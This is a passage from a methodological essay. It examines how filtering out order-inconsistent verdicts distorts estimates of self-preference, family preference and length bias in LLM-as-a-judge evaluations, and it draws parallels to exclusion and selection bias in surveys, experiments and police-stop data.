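Even a direct comparison of overall reversal rates could miss the problem. In the earlier example, the judge's own response was better on half the pairs and worse on the other half. A self-preference of 0.5 distorted the sample but raised the overall retention rate only from 50% to 51%, because retention rose on one half and fell by almost as much on the other.

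A useful test would therefore group the pairs by which response people prefer, as well as by who wrote each response. It would also have an outside judge, which wrote neither response, assess the same pairs to show how often its verdicts reverse. If self-preference affects which pairs survive the filter, the judge that wrote one of the responses should keep more pairs than the outside judge when its own response is better, and fewer when its own is somewhat worse. The two judges may also differ in how strongly a response's position sways them, so the contrast between the two groups of pairs is more informative than either judge's retention rate alone. For length bias, the same test would group pairs by whether the longer response is better or worse.

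## Experiments that compare filtered and full data

Few studies estimate a bias both with and without the inconsistent pairs. The most detailed comparison comes from Awuni and colleagues, who estimate family preference at 0.067 using all pairs and 0.211 using only consistent pairs.

### A panel of four model families

Awuni and colleagues collected responses from four families of open-weight models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) to 194 prompts, which gives six pairs of responses per prompt. One judge from each family compared every pair in both orders, for a total of 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments, or 4,656 results after combining the two orders. No judge judged its own responses, so the experiment measures family preference, not self-preference.

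A judge's support for a family is the average score it gave that family's responses, with half credit for inconsistent pairs. On average, responses received support of 0.551 from their own family's judge and 0.483 from the other judges. The Family Preference Score is the difference between these two averages, which is 0.067 when calculated from the unrounded figures, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.053 to 0.084.

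| Family that wrote the responses | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 |

The score compares judges on the same responses, so that a family does not look biased merely because it is strong. When Awuni and colleagues instead compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, the results had a correlation of 0.95 with the families' strength.

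Two human annotators, who did not know which model had written what, agreed on a verdict for 248 of the pairs that all four judges had assessed. On those pairs, adding the human verdict to a regression changed the family effect only from 0.370 to 0.382 in log-odds. Quality differences that people can see therefore do not seem to explain the preference.

### From 0.067 to 0.211

The filtered score is far outside the confidence interval around the full-data score, so the rule for inconsistent pairs affects the score much more here than sampling error does. The filter also changed each judge's share of the results, which was a quarter in the full data.

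| Judge | Pairs reversed | Pairs kept | Share of all kept pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 42.1% | 57.9% | 32% |
| Llama | 47.3% | 52.7% | 30% |
| Yi | 53.4% | 46.6% | 26% |
| Gemma | 78.8% | 21.2% | 12% |

Awuni and colleagues do not separate the causes of the rise, but these can be roughly estimated from their totals. The panel kept 44.6% of its pairs overall. If every judge had kept that share of every family's pairs, filtering would have raised the score by 0.083, from 0.067 to 0.150 (0.067 / 0.446). The remaining 0.061 of the rise reflects unequal retention across judges and across the families they judged.

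Differences between judges probably explain little of that remainder. Dividing each judge's lean towards its own family by that judge's retention rate, then averaging over the four judges, gives about 0.161. Most of the rest would have to come from judges reversing more often on some families' responses than on others. The paper gives no reversal rates at that level of detail.

Ties make the split less certain. After combining the two orders, 62.3% of the scores were fractions, but only 55.4% of pairs reversed. The other 7% of pairs presumably involve a tie in at least one order. If the filter dropped those pairs too, it kept only 37.7%, and the same division gives about 0.178. Unequal retention would then explain about 0.03 of the rise instead of 0.06.

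Filtering can also undo the control for quality when judges have different retention rates. In the full data, Qwen's judge seems to favor its own family by 0.084 because Qwen's responses are strong, and Yi's judge seems to disfavor its own by 0.080 because Yi's are weak. The corresponding figures for Llama and Gemma are 0.023 and −0.026, so the four roughly cancel. Dividing each figure by its judge's retention rate gives 0.145 for Qwen, −0.172 for Yi, 0.044 for Llama and −0.123 for Gemma, which average −0.026. The filtered score would therefore mix family preference with quality again, even if each judge reversed its judgments equally often on every family.

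For these reasons, Awuni and colleagues call the 0.211 "neither a corrected estimate nor a formal bound". The order-free figure depends on what the judges preferred in the pairs they reversed. The 0.067 is about right if they had no preference in those pairs, but far too low if they favoured their own families as much as they did elsewhere. They could also have disfavoured their own families, or favoured them even more strongly, so the order-free figure could be below 0.067 or above 0.211.

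Giving half credit for a reversed pair hides any preference the judge has on that pair. This affects Gemma most, because nearly four-fifths of its pairs add nothing to its measured preference. Gemma still gave its own responses more extra support than any other judge gave its own. The full-data score may therefore understate Gemma's preference in particular.

The direction of the result seems secure, since the score stayed positive in all 72 alternative analyses of the panel. The size of the score depends heavily on Qwen's judge, which is also the judge the filter gives the most weight. Removing Qwen's judge lowers the full-data score to 0.037, while removing any other judge leaves it between 0.071 and 0.091.

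### Why noise alone cannot reverse most pairs

Reversed pairs are more likely to hide a preference if the slot caused the reversals than if the judge was erratic. Awuni and colleagues test whether the slot played a part by using the fact that noise alone can reverse at most half of the pairs on average. If a judge picks its preferred response with probability *p* in each order, its verdicts can conflict in two ways, each with probability p(1 − p). The total, 2p(1 − p), reaches its maximum of one half when p = ½. This limit applies to every pair, so it also applies to the average over a mixture of easy and hard pairs.

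A judge that chooses only by slot, picking the first with probability *q*, reverses its verdict whenever it picks the same slot twice. This happens with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which is at least one half.

One formula covers both cases. Let the judge pick the target with probability ½ + a when the target comes first and ½ + b when it comes second. If the two verdicts are independent,

P(reversal) = ½ − 2ab

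For the judge that is only noisy, *a* and *b* are equal, so their product is never negative. The rate can exceed one half only if *a* and *b* have opposite signs, which means the slot determines which response the judge is more likely to pick.

Gemma's 78.8% is far above the limit. To produce that rate, pairs where the slot had this power would have to make up at least 58% of the total, even if Gemma reversed on all of them and on half of the others. Yi's 53.4% is weaker evidence because, with 1,164 pairs, it is only about two standard errors above one half. Llama and Qwen are below the limit, but their reversals are not necessarily noise, since a moderate slot pull can produce similar rates.

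With Gemma as the only judge, 58.3% of outcomes differed from those of the balanced panel. This difference could be mistaken for extreme family bias, but most of Gemma's verdicts went to the answer in the first slot.

If a judge can also call ties, and any change of verdict counts as inconsistent, the limit rises to two-thirds, the rate for a judge that picks at random among three options. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports a higher rate for Llama 3 8B, which gave inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of 1,120 pairs, compared with 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

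### An apparent bias that filtering removed

Filtering does not always make a bias look larger. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) had language models choose between two products or two scientific papers, one described by a person and the other by a language model. The models usually chose the machine-described option. The paper also warned that a habit of picking the first option can hide this preference. Suppose a model picks the first option regardless of content in 80% of comparisons, and picks the machine-described option in 90% of the rest. If the machine-described option comes first half the time, the model picks it in only 58% of all comparisons.

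A later version of the experiment added film summaries and used the same five models as writers and judges. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analysed its records to test whether the models favour their own text in particular. Like the family preference study, the analysis compared judges on the same texts. The 21,828 judgments show no clear self-preference. Models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, with a confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6.

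The records for 27 runs also show how often the judge picked the first text. The position of the texts determined the judge's choice for between 8% and 84% of the items in a run, with a median of 40%. When Żatuchin removed these items, the rate at which a judge chose the machine-written text changed by 14.5 percentage points on average and by 42.4 at most.

Llama 3.1 70B seems biased against its own product descriptions in the full data, but the apparent bias disappears when only consistent judgments are counted. In the full data, Llama chose its own descriptions over the human ones 63% of the time, while the other judges chose Llama's 83% of the time. The slot determined 72% of Llama's choices and only 26% of the other judges' choices. Among the items that each judge decided consistently, Llama chose its own descriptions about 96% of the time and the other judges chose them about 95% of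 the time.

With Mixtral's descriptions, the error was in the opposite direction. Before filtering, Mixtral chose its own text 12.1 points more often than the other judges did, which looks like self-preference. Here the slot determined 58% of the other judges' choices but 26% of Mixtral's. After filtering, the difference was 0.2 points.

In both cases, half credit pulled one side of the comparison towards 50% much more than the other, and the filter removed that distortion. The filtered figures may still be biased, because the filter kept only 28% of Llama's own items, and at 96% and 95% there is little room for a difference to appear.

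Żatuchin could make the comparison for four sets of texts. The average difference between a text's own model and other judges was −2.6 points with all the data and −2.5 points with the filter. Position decided 42% of choices when models judged their own texts and 41% when they judged other models' texts. Żatuchin concludes that position bias does not depend on whose text the model is judging. But the two percentages average over large differences in opposite directions, so they offer little reassurance about any one judge. They may be close partly because a judge with strong position bias raises both, one when it judges its own text and the other when it judges another model's. Llama, for example, picked the first option 92% of the time when it judged Mixtral's descriptions.

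The sample a filter keeps can also be hard to reproduce. GPT-3.5 judged the same set of film summaries twice in one day and picked the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in the other. A filter could have kept quite different items from the two runs. Żatuchin recommends recording the order of each trial and modelling its effect instead of removing the affected items.

### Consistent verdicts that all point the same way

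A filter can also make a tendency look universal. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave six judges an explicit rule for comparing two responses on five criteria. A judge could name a winner only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each response was better on at least one criterion, the judge had to call the pair undecided rather than settle the conflict by counting criteria.

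To rule out mistakes in reading the responses, Pan and colleagues showed the judges only a list of which response had won each criterion. All six judges got every clear win and exact tie right, but each also named winners in some of the 1,345 conflicts. Pan and colleagues then swapped the responses.

| Judge | Winner named in the original order | Same response in both orders | First slot in both orders | Winner in only one order |
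|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 1,091 | 176 | 766 | 319 |
| Qwen3-8B | 345 | 72 | 78 | 396 |
| Phi-4-14B | 301 | 165 | 0 | 272 |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 237 | 62 | 11 | 335 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 140 | 102 | 0 | 82 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 119 | 0 | 0 | 248 |

Five judges named the same winner in both orders on 4.6% to 13.1% of the conflicts, and Mistral never did. In all 577 of these cases, the judge chose the response that had won more criteria, which the rule forbade. The cases cover 282 distinct pairs and are not independent, because the same conflicts recur across judges.

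In the full data, one response had won more criteria than the other in 827 conflicts. GLM saw each of these conflicts twice, once in each order, and named a winner in 1,432 of the 1,654 trials. The share of choices that matched the majority of criteria was not published directly, but the published counts imply roughly 55% to 70%. After filtering, the share is 100%, mainly because the filter discards the many pairs on which GLM chose the first slot twice, once with the majority and once against it.

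In the other 518 conflicts, the two responses had won the same number of criteria. GLM still named a winner 771 times out of 1,036, and it always chose the response in the first slot. The filter removes all of these pairs. An analyst who saw only the consistent verdicts would learn that GLM counts criteria, but not that the slot drove most of its unsupported choices.

The filter leaves nothing to analyse for Mistral, although this judge broke the rule 119 times in one order and 129 times in the other. It did so only when the response with more criteria also came first, so its preference for the majority, though real, never appears in a consistent pair.

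The filter does not distort this estimate for EXAONE. Every winner EXAONE named had won more criteria, with or without the filter.

The judges in these results answered without reasoning first. Pan and colleagues also tested three models with reasoning enabled, using similar lists of criteria, and these broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments of conflicts.

### Uncertain questions and matched responses

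Roytburg and colleagues use a matched-response baseline to account for judges' uncertainty about the right answer. They measure how much more likely a judge is to choose its own wrong answer than another model's wrong answer to the same question. Across 37,448 pairs, 16 models and nine datasets, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline on average.

The 10.4% average combines large positive and negative biases that partly offset each other. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62.0% chance of winning, 19.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.2 3B gave its own wrong answers an 18.7% chance, 12.6 points less than it gave other models' wrong answers.

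Much apparent self-preference therefore seems to come from pairs on which the judge is uncertain. Reversals also concentrate on these pairs, at least for JEV, so a consistency filter would probably remove many of the pairs that Roytburg and colleagues correct for.

Even so, their study does not test the filter. It uses the judge's probabilities, keeps pairs whether or not the verdict reverses, and does not compare consistent pairs with inconsistent ones. Filtering and matching also solve different problems. A judge that is confidently wrong about a question may choose its own wrong answer in both orders. The filter would keep that vote and count it as self-preference, while the baseline would show that the judge supports other models' wrong answers just as strongly.

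Filtering could also change the surplus. Suppose a judge has no position bias and gives its own wrong answer a 40% chance of winning and another model's wrong answer a 36% chance, a surplus of 4 points. If its verdicts in the two orders are independent, its own wrong answers win 31% of consistent pairs and the other model's win 24%, so the surplus rises to 7 points.

Roytburg and colleagues measured how uncertain each judge was when it voted on its own wrong answers and when it voted on the matched ones. The two measures had a correlation of 0.85, which suggests that filtering might remove similar numbers of pairs from both sides of the comparison. But even if average uncertainty is similar, the same questions might not survive on both sides. A direct test would apply the filter to both sets of comparisons and check whether the surplus changes.

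### Length bias

No published study appears to report both filtered and full-data estimates of length bias. The closest evidence concerns methods that combine judgments from both response orders without dropping pairs. Xu and colleagues tested one such method, a majority vote over both orders, on a benchmark that isolates the effect of padding. The judges' correctness score was 0.61 with or without the vote, while adjusting for length raised it to 0.85. This would be expected if judges favor padding in either position, because swapping the responses would not change that preference.

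Such a judge could favour the longer response in both orders, and a filter would then keep its biased verdicts. If the longer response is clearly worse, quality and length favour different responses, and the judge may change its verdict when the order is swapped. Soumik found signs of this on pairs from LLMBar, in which the worse answer is designed to be attractive. Scoring reversals as ties lowered accuracy by 11.1 points for GPT-4o, 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.5 for Llama. These pairs always have a right answer, so the drop means that many correct verdicts changed when the order was swapped. Length is only one of the features that can make a bad answer attractive.

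The likely size of the distortion depends on the judge and the test. Norman and colleagues measured a length bias below 0.011 for all 21 of their judges on MT-Bench. GPT-4o-mini had the largest bias, at 0.010, and reversed its judgment on 12.7% of pairs. If its score behaves like a difference in win rates, filtering would raise it only to about 0.0115. Soumik found much larger effects on pairs where one response had extra text added. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama favoured the longer response by 0.24 to 0.44, while Claude favoured the shorter one by 0.12. Filtering could distort these estimates much more, especially in comparisons between judges that reverse at different rates.

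### Ties in human votes

Human votes allow a milder version of the same comparison, because people can say that two responses are equally good. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined pairs of models on Chatbot Arena that had at least 200 non-tie votes. The median tie rate was 11.4% overall and 21.1% for pairs of models close in strength. Dropping ties therefore removes a larger share of votes from close contests, much as the consistency filter tends to remove close pairs of responses.

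The study calculated each model's lead in three ways: dropping ties, counting each tie as half a vote for both models, and counting each against one of them. For closely matched models, the leads were small under all three rules, and confirming them would take thousands of votes. With a tie rate of 21.1%, dropping ties makes a lead about 27% larger than counting them as half votes does. This increase is much smaller than the threefold rise in the family preference panel, where the judges reversed on more than half of their pairs.

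## Evidence from studies that drop inconsistent or inattentive people

Survey researchers have long faced the same choice about whether to drop people who contradict themselves or seem inattentive. Some of their studies report results with and without the dropped cases, which is rare in research on LLM judges. Random assignment also gives their experiments a benchmark, the estimate they would have gotten if nobody had been dropped.

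### Contradictory answers in choice surveys

In a discrete choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between options that differ in several features, such as medicines with different prices and side effects. Researchers infer from the choices how much each feature matters. Many also check whether the answers make sense, for example by including an option that is clearly worse than the alternative, or by repeating an earlier question to see whether the person answers it the same way.

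Some health economists deleted the answers of people who failed such tests. Lancsar and Louviere (2006), in *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments*, caution that deletion may remove valid preferences, cause selection bias and reduce statistical power. They add that these answers may be consistent with random utility theory, which treats a choice as a preference plus a random component. Under that theory, someone with a weak preference will sometimes change their answer, as the logistic judge in the earlier model does.

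*Understanding rational non-adherence to medications*, an Australian survey with 161 responses, compared results with and without respondents who failed either of two checks. About 91% passed the first by choosing better options over worse ones, and 77% passed the second by giving the same answer to a repeated question. Excluding those who failed the first check did not change the estimates. Excluding those who failed the second did not change the relative importance of the features, so the researchers kept everyone.

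This result is reassuring about the order of the features, but less so about the size of the effects. A filter that multiplied every estimate by the same factor would not change their relative importance. The earlier model predicts this kind of error for judges, since filtering doubles the log-odds when all pairs share one preference. An evaluation team that wants to measure the size of a judge's self-preference would also need to compare the sizes of the filtered and unfiltered estimates.

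### Health values with and without inconsistent respondents

Health economists often use a method called time trade-off, in which people say how many years of life they would give up to avoid living with a certain condition. The economists use the answers to place each condition on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is death.

In *Health State Utilities Associated With Treatment Burden in Cystic Fibrosis*, patients valued descriptions of life with different amounts of treatment. Seventeen of them, or 33%, gave inconsistent answers. Adding more physiotherapy or another inhaled medicine to a description significantly lowered its value only when these patients were excluded.

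A smaller sample usually makes significance harder to reach, so the consistent participants must have reported larger or less variable differences. The filter may just have removed noise, but it could also have created part of the effect, because in these surveys an inconsistent answer often means someone valued a worse condition above a better one.

Suppose 51 people value two descriptions, one with more treatment than the other. Seventeen value the heavier treatment 0.05 lower, 17 value both the same and 17 value the heavier treatment 0.05 higher, so the average difference is zero. If the researcher drops the last 17 as inconsistent, the heavier treatment appears to lower the value by 0.025 on average. This bias comes from dropping people because of their answers, so it could be present even though the study found no significant differences in background or health between its consistent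 and inconsistent participants.

The consistency filter for LLM judges is safer in this respect because it does not depend on which response the judge prefers. It can enlarge a judge's measured preference on a set of pairs, but it cannot create one if the judge's choices are evenly split.

Different exclusion rules can also move the results in opposite directions. *Estimation of Health State Utility Values in Fabry Disease*, a study of a rare inherited disease, tested seven sets of rules. The values followed the same logical pattern each time, but their levels changed. They were highest when the researchers removed only people who did not rate pain as the least severe condition, and lowest when the researchers also removed people who finished very quickly or gave every condition the same value. At least one condition had an average value below zero, meaning worse than death, under five of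 the seven sets of rules, but none did under the other two.

Exclusion can also make a sample less representative. *Exclusion Criteria in National Health State Valuation Studies* (Engel, Bansback and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 76 analyses of national surveys and found exclusion rates from 0% to 65%. The excluded people tended to be older, less educated and less healthy, yet the surveys are supposed to represent the values of a whole country.

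An inconsistent answer is not always the respondent's fault. *Logical inconsistencies in time trade-off valuation of EQ-5D-5L health states*, a study in China using a standard description of health, found that inconsistency was related to the interviewer and the interview process as well as to the respondent. Similarly, an LLM judge's consistency can depend on the order in which it is shown the responses.

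### How a check after treatment can create an effect

Many experiments include a manipulation check, a question that tests whether participants noticed or understood the treatment. Researchers often drop those who fail. In *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019) found 59 articles and 36 dissertations that dropped participants this way, in fields including political science, psychology and marketing.

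The check comes after the treatment, so the treatment can influence who passes. Aronow and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of people, in which the treatment doesn't change anyone's opinion.

| Type | Opinion score | Passes after treatment 1 | Passes after treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | No | Yes |
| B | 0 | Yes | No |
| C | 0 | Yes | Yes |

Random assignment puts about the same mix of people in both groups, so the average score in each is one third when everyone is included. If the researcher drops everyone who fails, the first group contains only types B and C and averages 0, while the second contains only types A and C and averages one half. The treatments now seem to differ by half a point, although neither has any effect.

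Two thirds of the participants pass in each group, but equal pass rates do not show that dropping the rest is safe. Likewise, an LLM judge that generated one of the responses and an outside judge may keep different pairs even if their retention rates are the same.

Aronow and colleagues found a real example when they repeated a survey experiment by Press, Sagan and Valentino on public support for nuclear weapons. Participants read an article about a possible strike on an Al Qaeda nuclear laboratory. It described a nuclear strike as 90% effective and a conventional strike as 90%, 70% or 45% effective, depending on the condition. Participants then answered a check question about how the article had compared the two kinds of weapon. The original study dropped anyone who answered incorrectly, but the replication, with more than 2,700 participants, kept everyone.

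Dropping participants who failed the check made support for a nuclear strike seem to rise steadily as the conventional option became less effective. With everyone included, support was almost the same whether the conventional option was 70% or 45% effective. Some participants failed the check because they mistook the conventional option's moderate disadvantage for a large one. Their answers were still a genuine response to the article, and including them strengthened the original study's conclusion that the public has no strong taboo against using nuclear weapons.

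The replication also shows that similar failure rates can mislead, because different kinds of people may fail in each condition. In two of the conditions, 6.4% and 7.5% of participants failed, which is not a significant difference, but women made up 24.9% of those who failed in one and 63.7% in the other.

Sometimes a check partly measures what people believed before the experiment. In *How Dropping Subjects Who Failed Manipulation Checks Can Bias Your Results* (2022), participants read a fictional news story about either economic decline or prosperity, then said which it described. Their answers partly reflected what they already thought about the economy. Dropping those who failed therefore mixed the effect of the story with that of existing beliefs, and the results supported a hypothesis that was probably false.

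Suppose a story about decline and a story about prosperity each go to 50 pessimists and 50 optimists. Everyone whose beliefs match the story passes the check, but only 30 of the 50 whose beliefs conflict with it do. The filter keeps 80 people in each group. Pessimists are then 62.5% of those who read about decline and 37.5% of those who read about prosperity, so any opinion that pessimists tend to hold will look like an effect of the story. Self-preference can similarly change the mix of pairs that a consistency filter keeps.

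### An estimate that changes sign

Selecting participants after treatment can reverse an effect. In *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) asked 1,182 people whether they would vote to keep Allison Eid on the Colorado Supreme Court. A randomly chosen group also learned that Donald Trump had named her as a possible nominee for the US Supreme Court. This information lowered support for her by 0.214 on a four-point scale.

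Participants then rated how liberal or conservative Eid was. Montgomery and colleagues split the sample by how far each participant's rating was from their own position.

| Participants | Number | Estimated effect of the endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,182 | −0.214 |
| Within one point of Eid | 504 | +0.257 |
| More than one point from Eid | 674 | −0.460 |

The endorsement made Eid seem more conservative, raising her average rating from 3.8 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. As a result, the people who felt close to her were more conservative with the endorsement than without it, with average positions of 4.6 and 3.7. The positive estimate therefore compares more conservative people who knew about the endorsement with more centrist people who did not.

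The treatment in this experiment affected the variable that decided who was in each subset. This creates the same problem as dropping people who fail a check, although nobody failed one here. Montgomery and colleagues reviewed 75 experimental studies published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014. They found that 46.7% selected cases or adjusted their results using a variable that the treatment might have affected, and about a quarter dropped cases or analysed subsets on this basis.

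### When selection hides discrimination

Discrimination itself can also determine which cases enter the data. Coppock (2019) discusses an experiment by White and colleagues, who emailed election officials under names that suggested either a Latino or a non-Latino white sender. Officials answered 70.5% of the emails from white names and 64.8% of those from Latino names. The researchers also compared how friendly the replies were. If the least friendly officials ignored Latino senders but answered white ones, the replies would make officials seem friendlier to Latino senders than they really were.

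Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, describe the same problem in police data. Many studies use records of stops to test whether officers use force more often against minority civilians. These records leave out people whom officers saw but did not stop. If race affects who gets stopped, stopped civilians of different races are not comparable.

Suppose police see 1,000 white and 1,000 minority civilians in identical circumstances. In each group, 100 are committing a serious offence and 200 are doing something mildly suspicious. Officers stop everyone committing a serious offence, but only the minority civilians among those doing something mildly suspicious. They use force in 30% of the stops for serious offences and 5% of the other stops, regardless of the person's race.

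| | White civilians | Minority civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Seen by police | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stopped | 100 | 300 |
| Subjected to force | 30 | 40 |
| Force per stop | 30% | 13% |
| Force per person seen | 3% | 4% |

In the records, police appear to treat white civilians more harshly, even though they use force more often against minority civilians in the same circumstances. The extra stops of minority civilians are mostly for minor matters, so they lower that group's rate of force per stop.

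Knox and colleagues show that comparing stops understates discrimination under four assumptions:

- Police record every encounter in which they use force.
- Officers never stop a white civilian in circumstances where they would let a minority civilian pass.
- Force is at least as likely in encounters where officers would stop anyone as in those where they would stop only a minority civilian.
- After accounting for the recorded circumstances, officers encounter white and minority civilians in comparable situations.

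They then derive a correction. Let ρ be the share of minority stops that would not have happened if the civilian had been white. For the minority civilians whom police stopped, the effect of race on force is

effect of race = recorded difference in force + ρ × (rate of force in white stops)

In the example, the recorded difference is −16.7 percentage points and ρ is two thirds. Adding two thirds of 30 to the recorded difference gives an effect of +3.3 points. This is correct because 10 of the 300 stopped minority civilians faced force they would have avoided if they had been white.

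Knox and colleagues applied their method to about 5 million stops in New York City from 2003 to 2013, which Fryer had analysed earlier. The usual method suggests that racial bias led police to handcuff 10,000 Black and Hispanic civilians, while the corrected estimate is about 56,000. The correction also raises the estimated share of force against these groups that was discriminatory from 10% to 39%.

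These figures depend heavily on ρ, which cannot be determined from the records. Knox and colleagues took their values of ρ from earlier research, 0.32 for Black civilians and 0.35 for Hispanic civilians. The *Corrigendum* (2026) explains that a coding error had set ρ to 0.35 for both groups in one set of results. Correcting the error changed those estimates slightly but did not change any of the conclusions.

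The other assumptions are also open to dispute. Officers may stop white people in mostly Black neighbourhoods because they suspect them of buying drugs, which would violate the second assumption, but Knox and colleagues found similar results after removing stops for suspected drug transactions. The fourth assumption is stronger, and testing it requires data on people police did not stop.

Part of the disagreement is about which question to answer with the records. Fryer had argued that regression can recover the effect of race if race is as good as random once the analysis accounts for recorded circumstances. Knox and colleagues reply that this is not enough when race also affects whom officers stop. However, an analyst might ask only whether officers treat people differently after stopping them. In the example, they do not, and the records would show this if they distinguished serious stops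 from minor ones. Officers use force in 30% of serious stops for both groups.

That narrower analysis would miss the 10 cases of force in stops that would not have happened to white civilians. It also requires records detailed enough to make the stops comparable. Knox and colleagues consider it implausible that records are this detailed, because an officer's suspicion is hard to capture in a report and affects both the decision to stop someone and the decision to use force.

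Better data would remove some of these difficulties. Knox and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, researchers could estimate the overall effect of race if they also had the total numbers of white and minority civilians whom police encounter, grouped by circumstances where necessary. New York police have had to report all investigative encounters since July 2024, including those that do not require reasonable suspicion, according to the Thurgood Marshall Institute's *Analyzing the first year of NYC police encounter data*. But these reports still leave out people whom officers notice and do not approach.

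### How well the comparison fits LLM judges

In all these examples, the trait under study may affect which data remain. Self-preference can change which pairs a judge decides consistently, just as discrimination can change whom police stop. But the error for LLM judges need not be in the same direction as the error in the police records.

Knox and colleagues' second assumption is that being in a minority can add police stops but never prevent them. Self-preference, however, can make a judge consistent on some pairs and inconsistent on others. A filter can therefore exaggerate self-preference on some sets of pairs and hide it on others.

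The two settings also differ in whether the missing outcomes are known. If police did not stop someone, they did not use force, so that outcome is known to be zero. For an inconsistent pair, the judge's order-free preference is unknown.

Evaluation teams have much better data than most of these researchers had. They have both verdicts on every discarded pair, so they can calculate the result with and without the filter. Aronow and colleagues could not put limits on the possible error in the original nuclear weapons study because they didn't know what share of participants it had dropped. Teams can also have an outside judge assess the same pairs, whereas nobody can observe how an officer would have treated the same person in the same encounter if that person were of another race.

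Repeating a question is also easier with a model than with a person, who may remember the first answer and repeat it to seem consistent. A model that has no access to its earlier verdicts can judge the same pair many times, which helps separate random changes from the effect of order.

Survey researchers usually drop a whole person, while the consistency filter drops individual pairs. Removing an unreliable judge from a panel is closer to what survey researchers do. It changes which judges the result describes, but not the mix of pairs for the remaining judges. In the panel of Awuni and colleagues, removing any one judge changed the family preference much less than dropping the inconsistent pairs did.

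Including people who did not read the treatment usually makes its average effect smaller, because they cannot respond to it. Half credit similarly pulls an LLM judge's measured preference towards zero. In a randomised experiment, the full-sample estimate still measures the average effect of assigning the treatment, and Aronow and colleagues recommend that researchers focus on it. A full-data estimate for an LLM judge measures the average support a response receives when each order is equally common, which is not the same as the judge's order-free preference.

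### When dropping is justified

The case for dropping participants is strongest when direct evidence shows that they did not do the task. In *Assessment of health state utilities in dermatology*, participants took five seconds or less for 21% of their valuations, and 31% of participants gave all five conditions the same value. The researchers removed most of the sample, leaving 525 of the 1,684 people who had been willing to trade any years of life. Five seconds is too short to consider such a question properly, so those answers are probably poor evidence of the person's values.

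Identical answers are weaker evidence of carelessness, because some people may see no important difference between the conditions. In the cystic fibrosis study, nine participants gave up the same number of years for every description. They were older than the others (average age 41, compared with 32) and may have cared less about the extra treatment.

A person's explanation can help distinguish a mistake from an unusual preference. In *Is the value of a life or life-year saved context specific?*, 8 of 274 respondents chose a clearly inferior option. One picked the more expensive option and explained that it "costs less". The researchers concluded that these respondents were better described as careless than as irrational. But most of the eight gave detailed and reasonable explanations for their choices, so deleting all their answers would have discarded useful information.

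The timing of a check matters as much as its type. Aronow and colleagues show that researchers can safely drop people who fail a check given before the treatment, because the treatment cannot have influenced who fails, though the estimate then applies only to people who pass. *Analyze the attentive and bypass bias* proposes such a check, in which everyone reads the same short passage and answers factual questions about it before the experiment starts. In several replications, treatment effects were stronger among people who did better on these questions.

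An early check can influence how people respond to the experiment that follows. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) analyses the trade-off between this priming bias and post-treatment bias for questions that researchers ask before a treatment. The trade-off is largely avoidable with LLM judges, because a team can run the check and the main comparison in separate conversations.

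A team could first test an LLM judge on control pairs in which one response is obviously worse and neither was written by a model from the judge's own family. A judge that often picks the worse response, or changes its verdict when the order is swapped, may be unable to do the task, and the team can exclude it before measuring self-preference. The team can also exclude individual verdicts for technical reasons, such as a prompt that was cut off before the second response, but it should check whether this happens more often with long responses.

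An inconsistent verdict on an ordinary pair is much weaker evidence that the judge failed to read the responses, because the two responses are often close in quality. Dropping these verdicts is more like removing survey respondents with weak opinions than removing those who did not read the question.

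## Statistical corrections: selection models, weighting and keeping every verdict

Economists have a standard correction for data in which outcomes are missing for reasons connected with the outcomes themselves. It fits an LLM judge's consistent pairs poorly, so it is usually better to keep every verdict and model the effect of order.

### Heckman's two equations

Suppose a researcher wants to know how education affects women's wages. She sees wages only for women who have jobs, and women who would earn little may be less likely to take one. Heckman (1977), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, the working paper behind a well-known 1979 article, describes such data with two equations:

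a case is kept if Zα + v > 0

outcome = Xβ + ε

Z stands for the recorded things that affect whether a case is kept, and X for those that affect the outcome. The coefficients α and β measure their effects, while v and ε cover everything unrecorded. If v and ε are correlated, the kept cases have unusual values of ε. When both follow a normal distribution and v has a variance of 1, the average outcome among the kept cases is

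Xβ + cλ, where λ = φ(Zα) / Φ(Zα)

Here c is the covariance of v and ε, φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a given point, and Φ is the area under the curve up to that point, which is the chance that the case is kept. The ratio λ, called the inverse Mills ratio, is about 0.2 for a case with a 90% chance of being kept, 0.8 for a 50% chance and 1.4 for a 20% chance.

A regression on the kept cases omits the term cλ, so Heckman treats selection bias as a kind of omitted-variable bias. *Models for Sample Selection Bias* (Winship and Mare, 1992) describes his correction in three steps. The analyst first uses all the cases to estimate α with a probit model, which uses a normal curve to predict a yes-or-no result. She then calculates λ for each kept case and finally adds it to the outcome regression as another variable.

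The parts of Heckman's model correspond to judge data as follows.

| Part of the model | Women's wages | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Kept or not | Has a job | Picks the same response in both orders |
| Outcome | Wage | Whether that response is the target |
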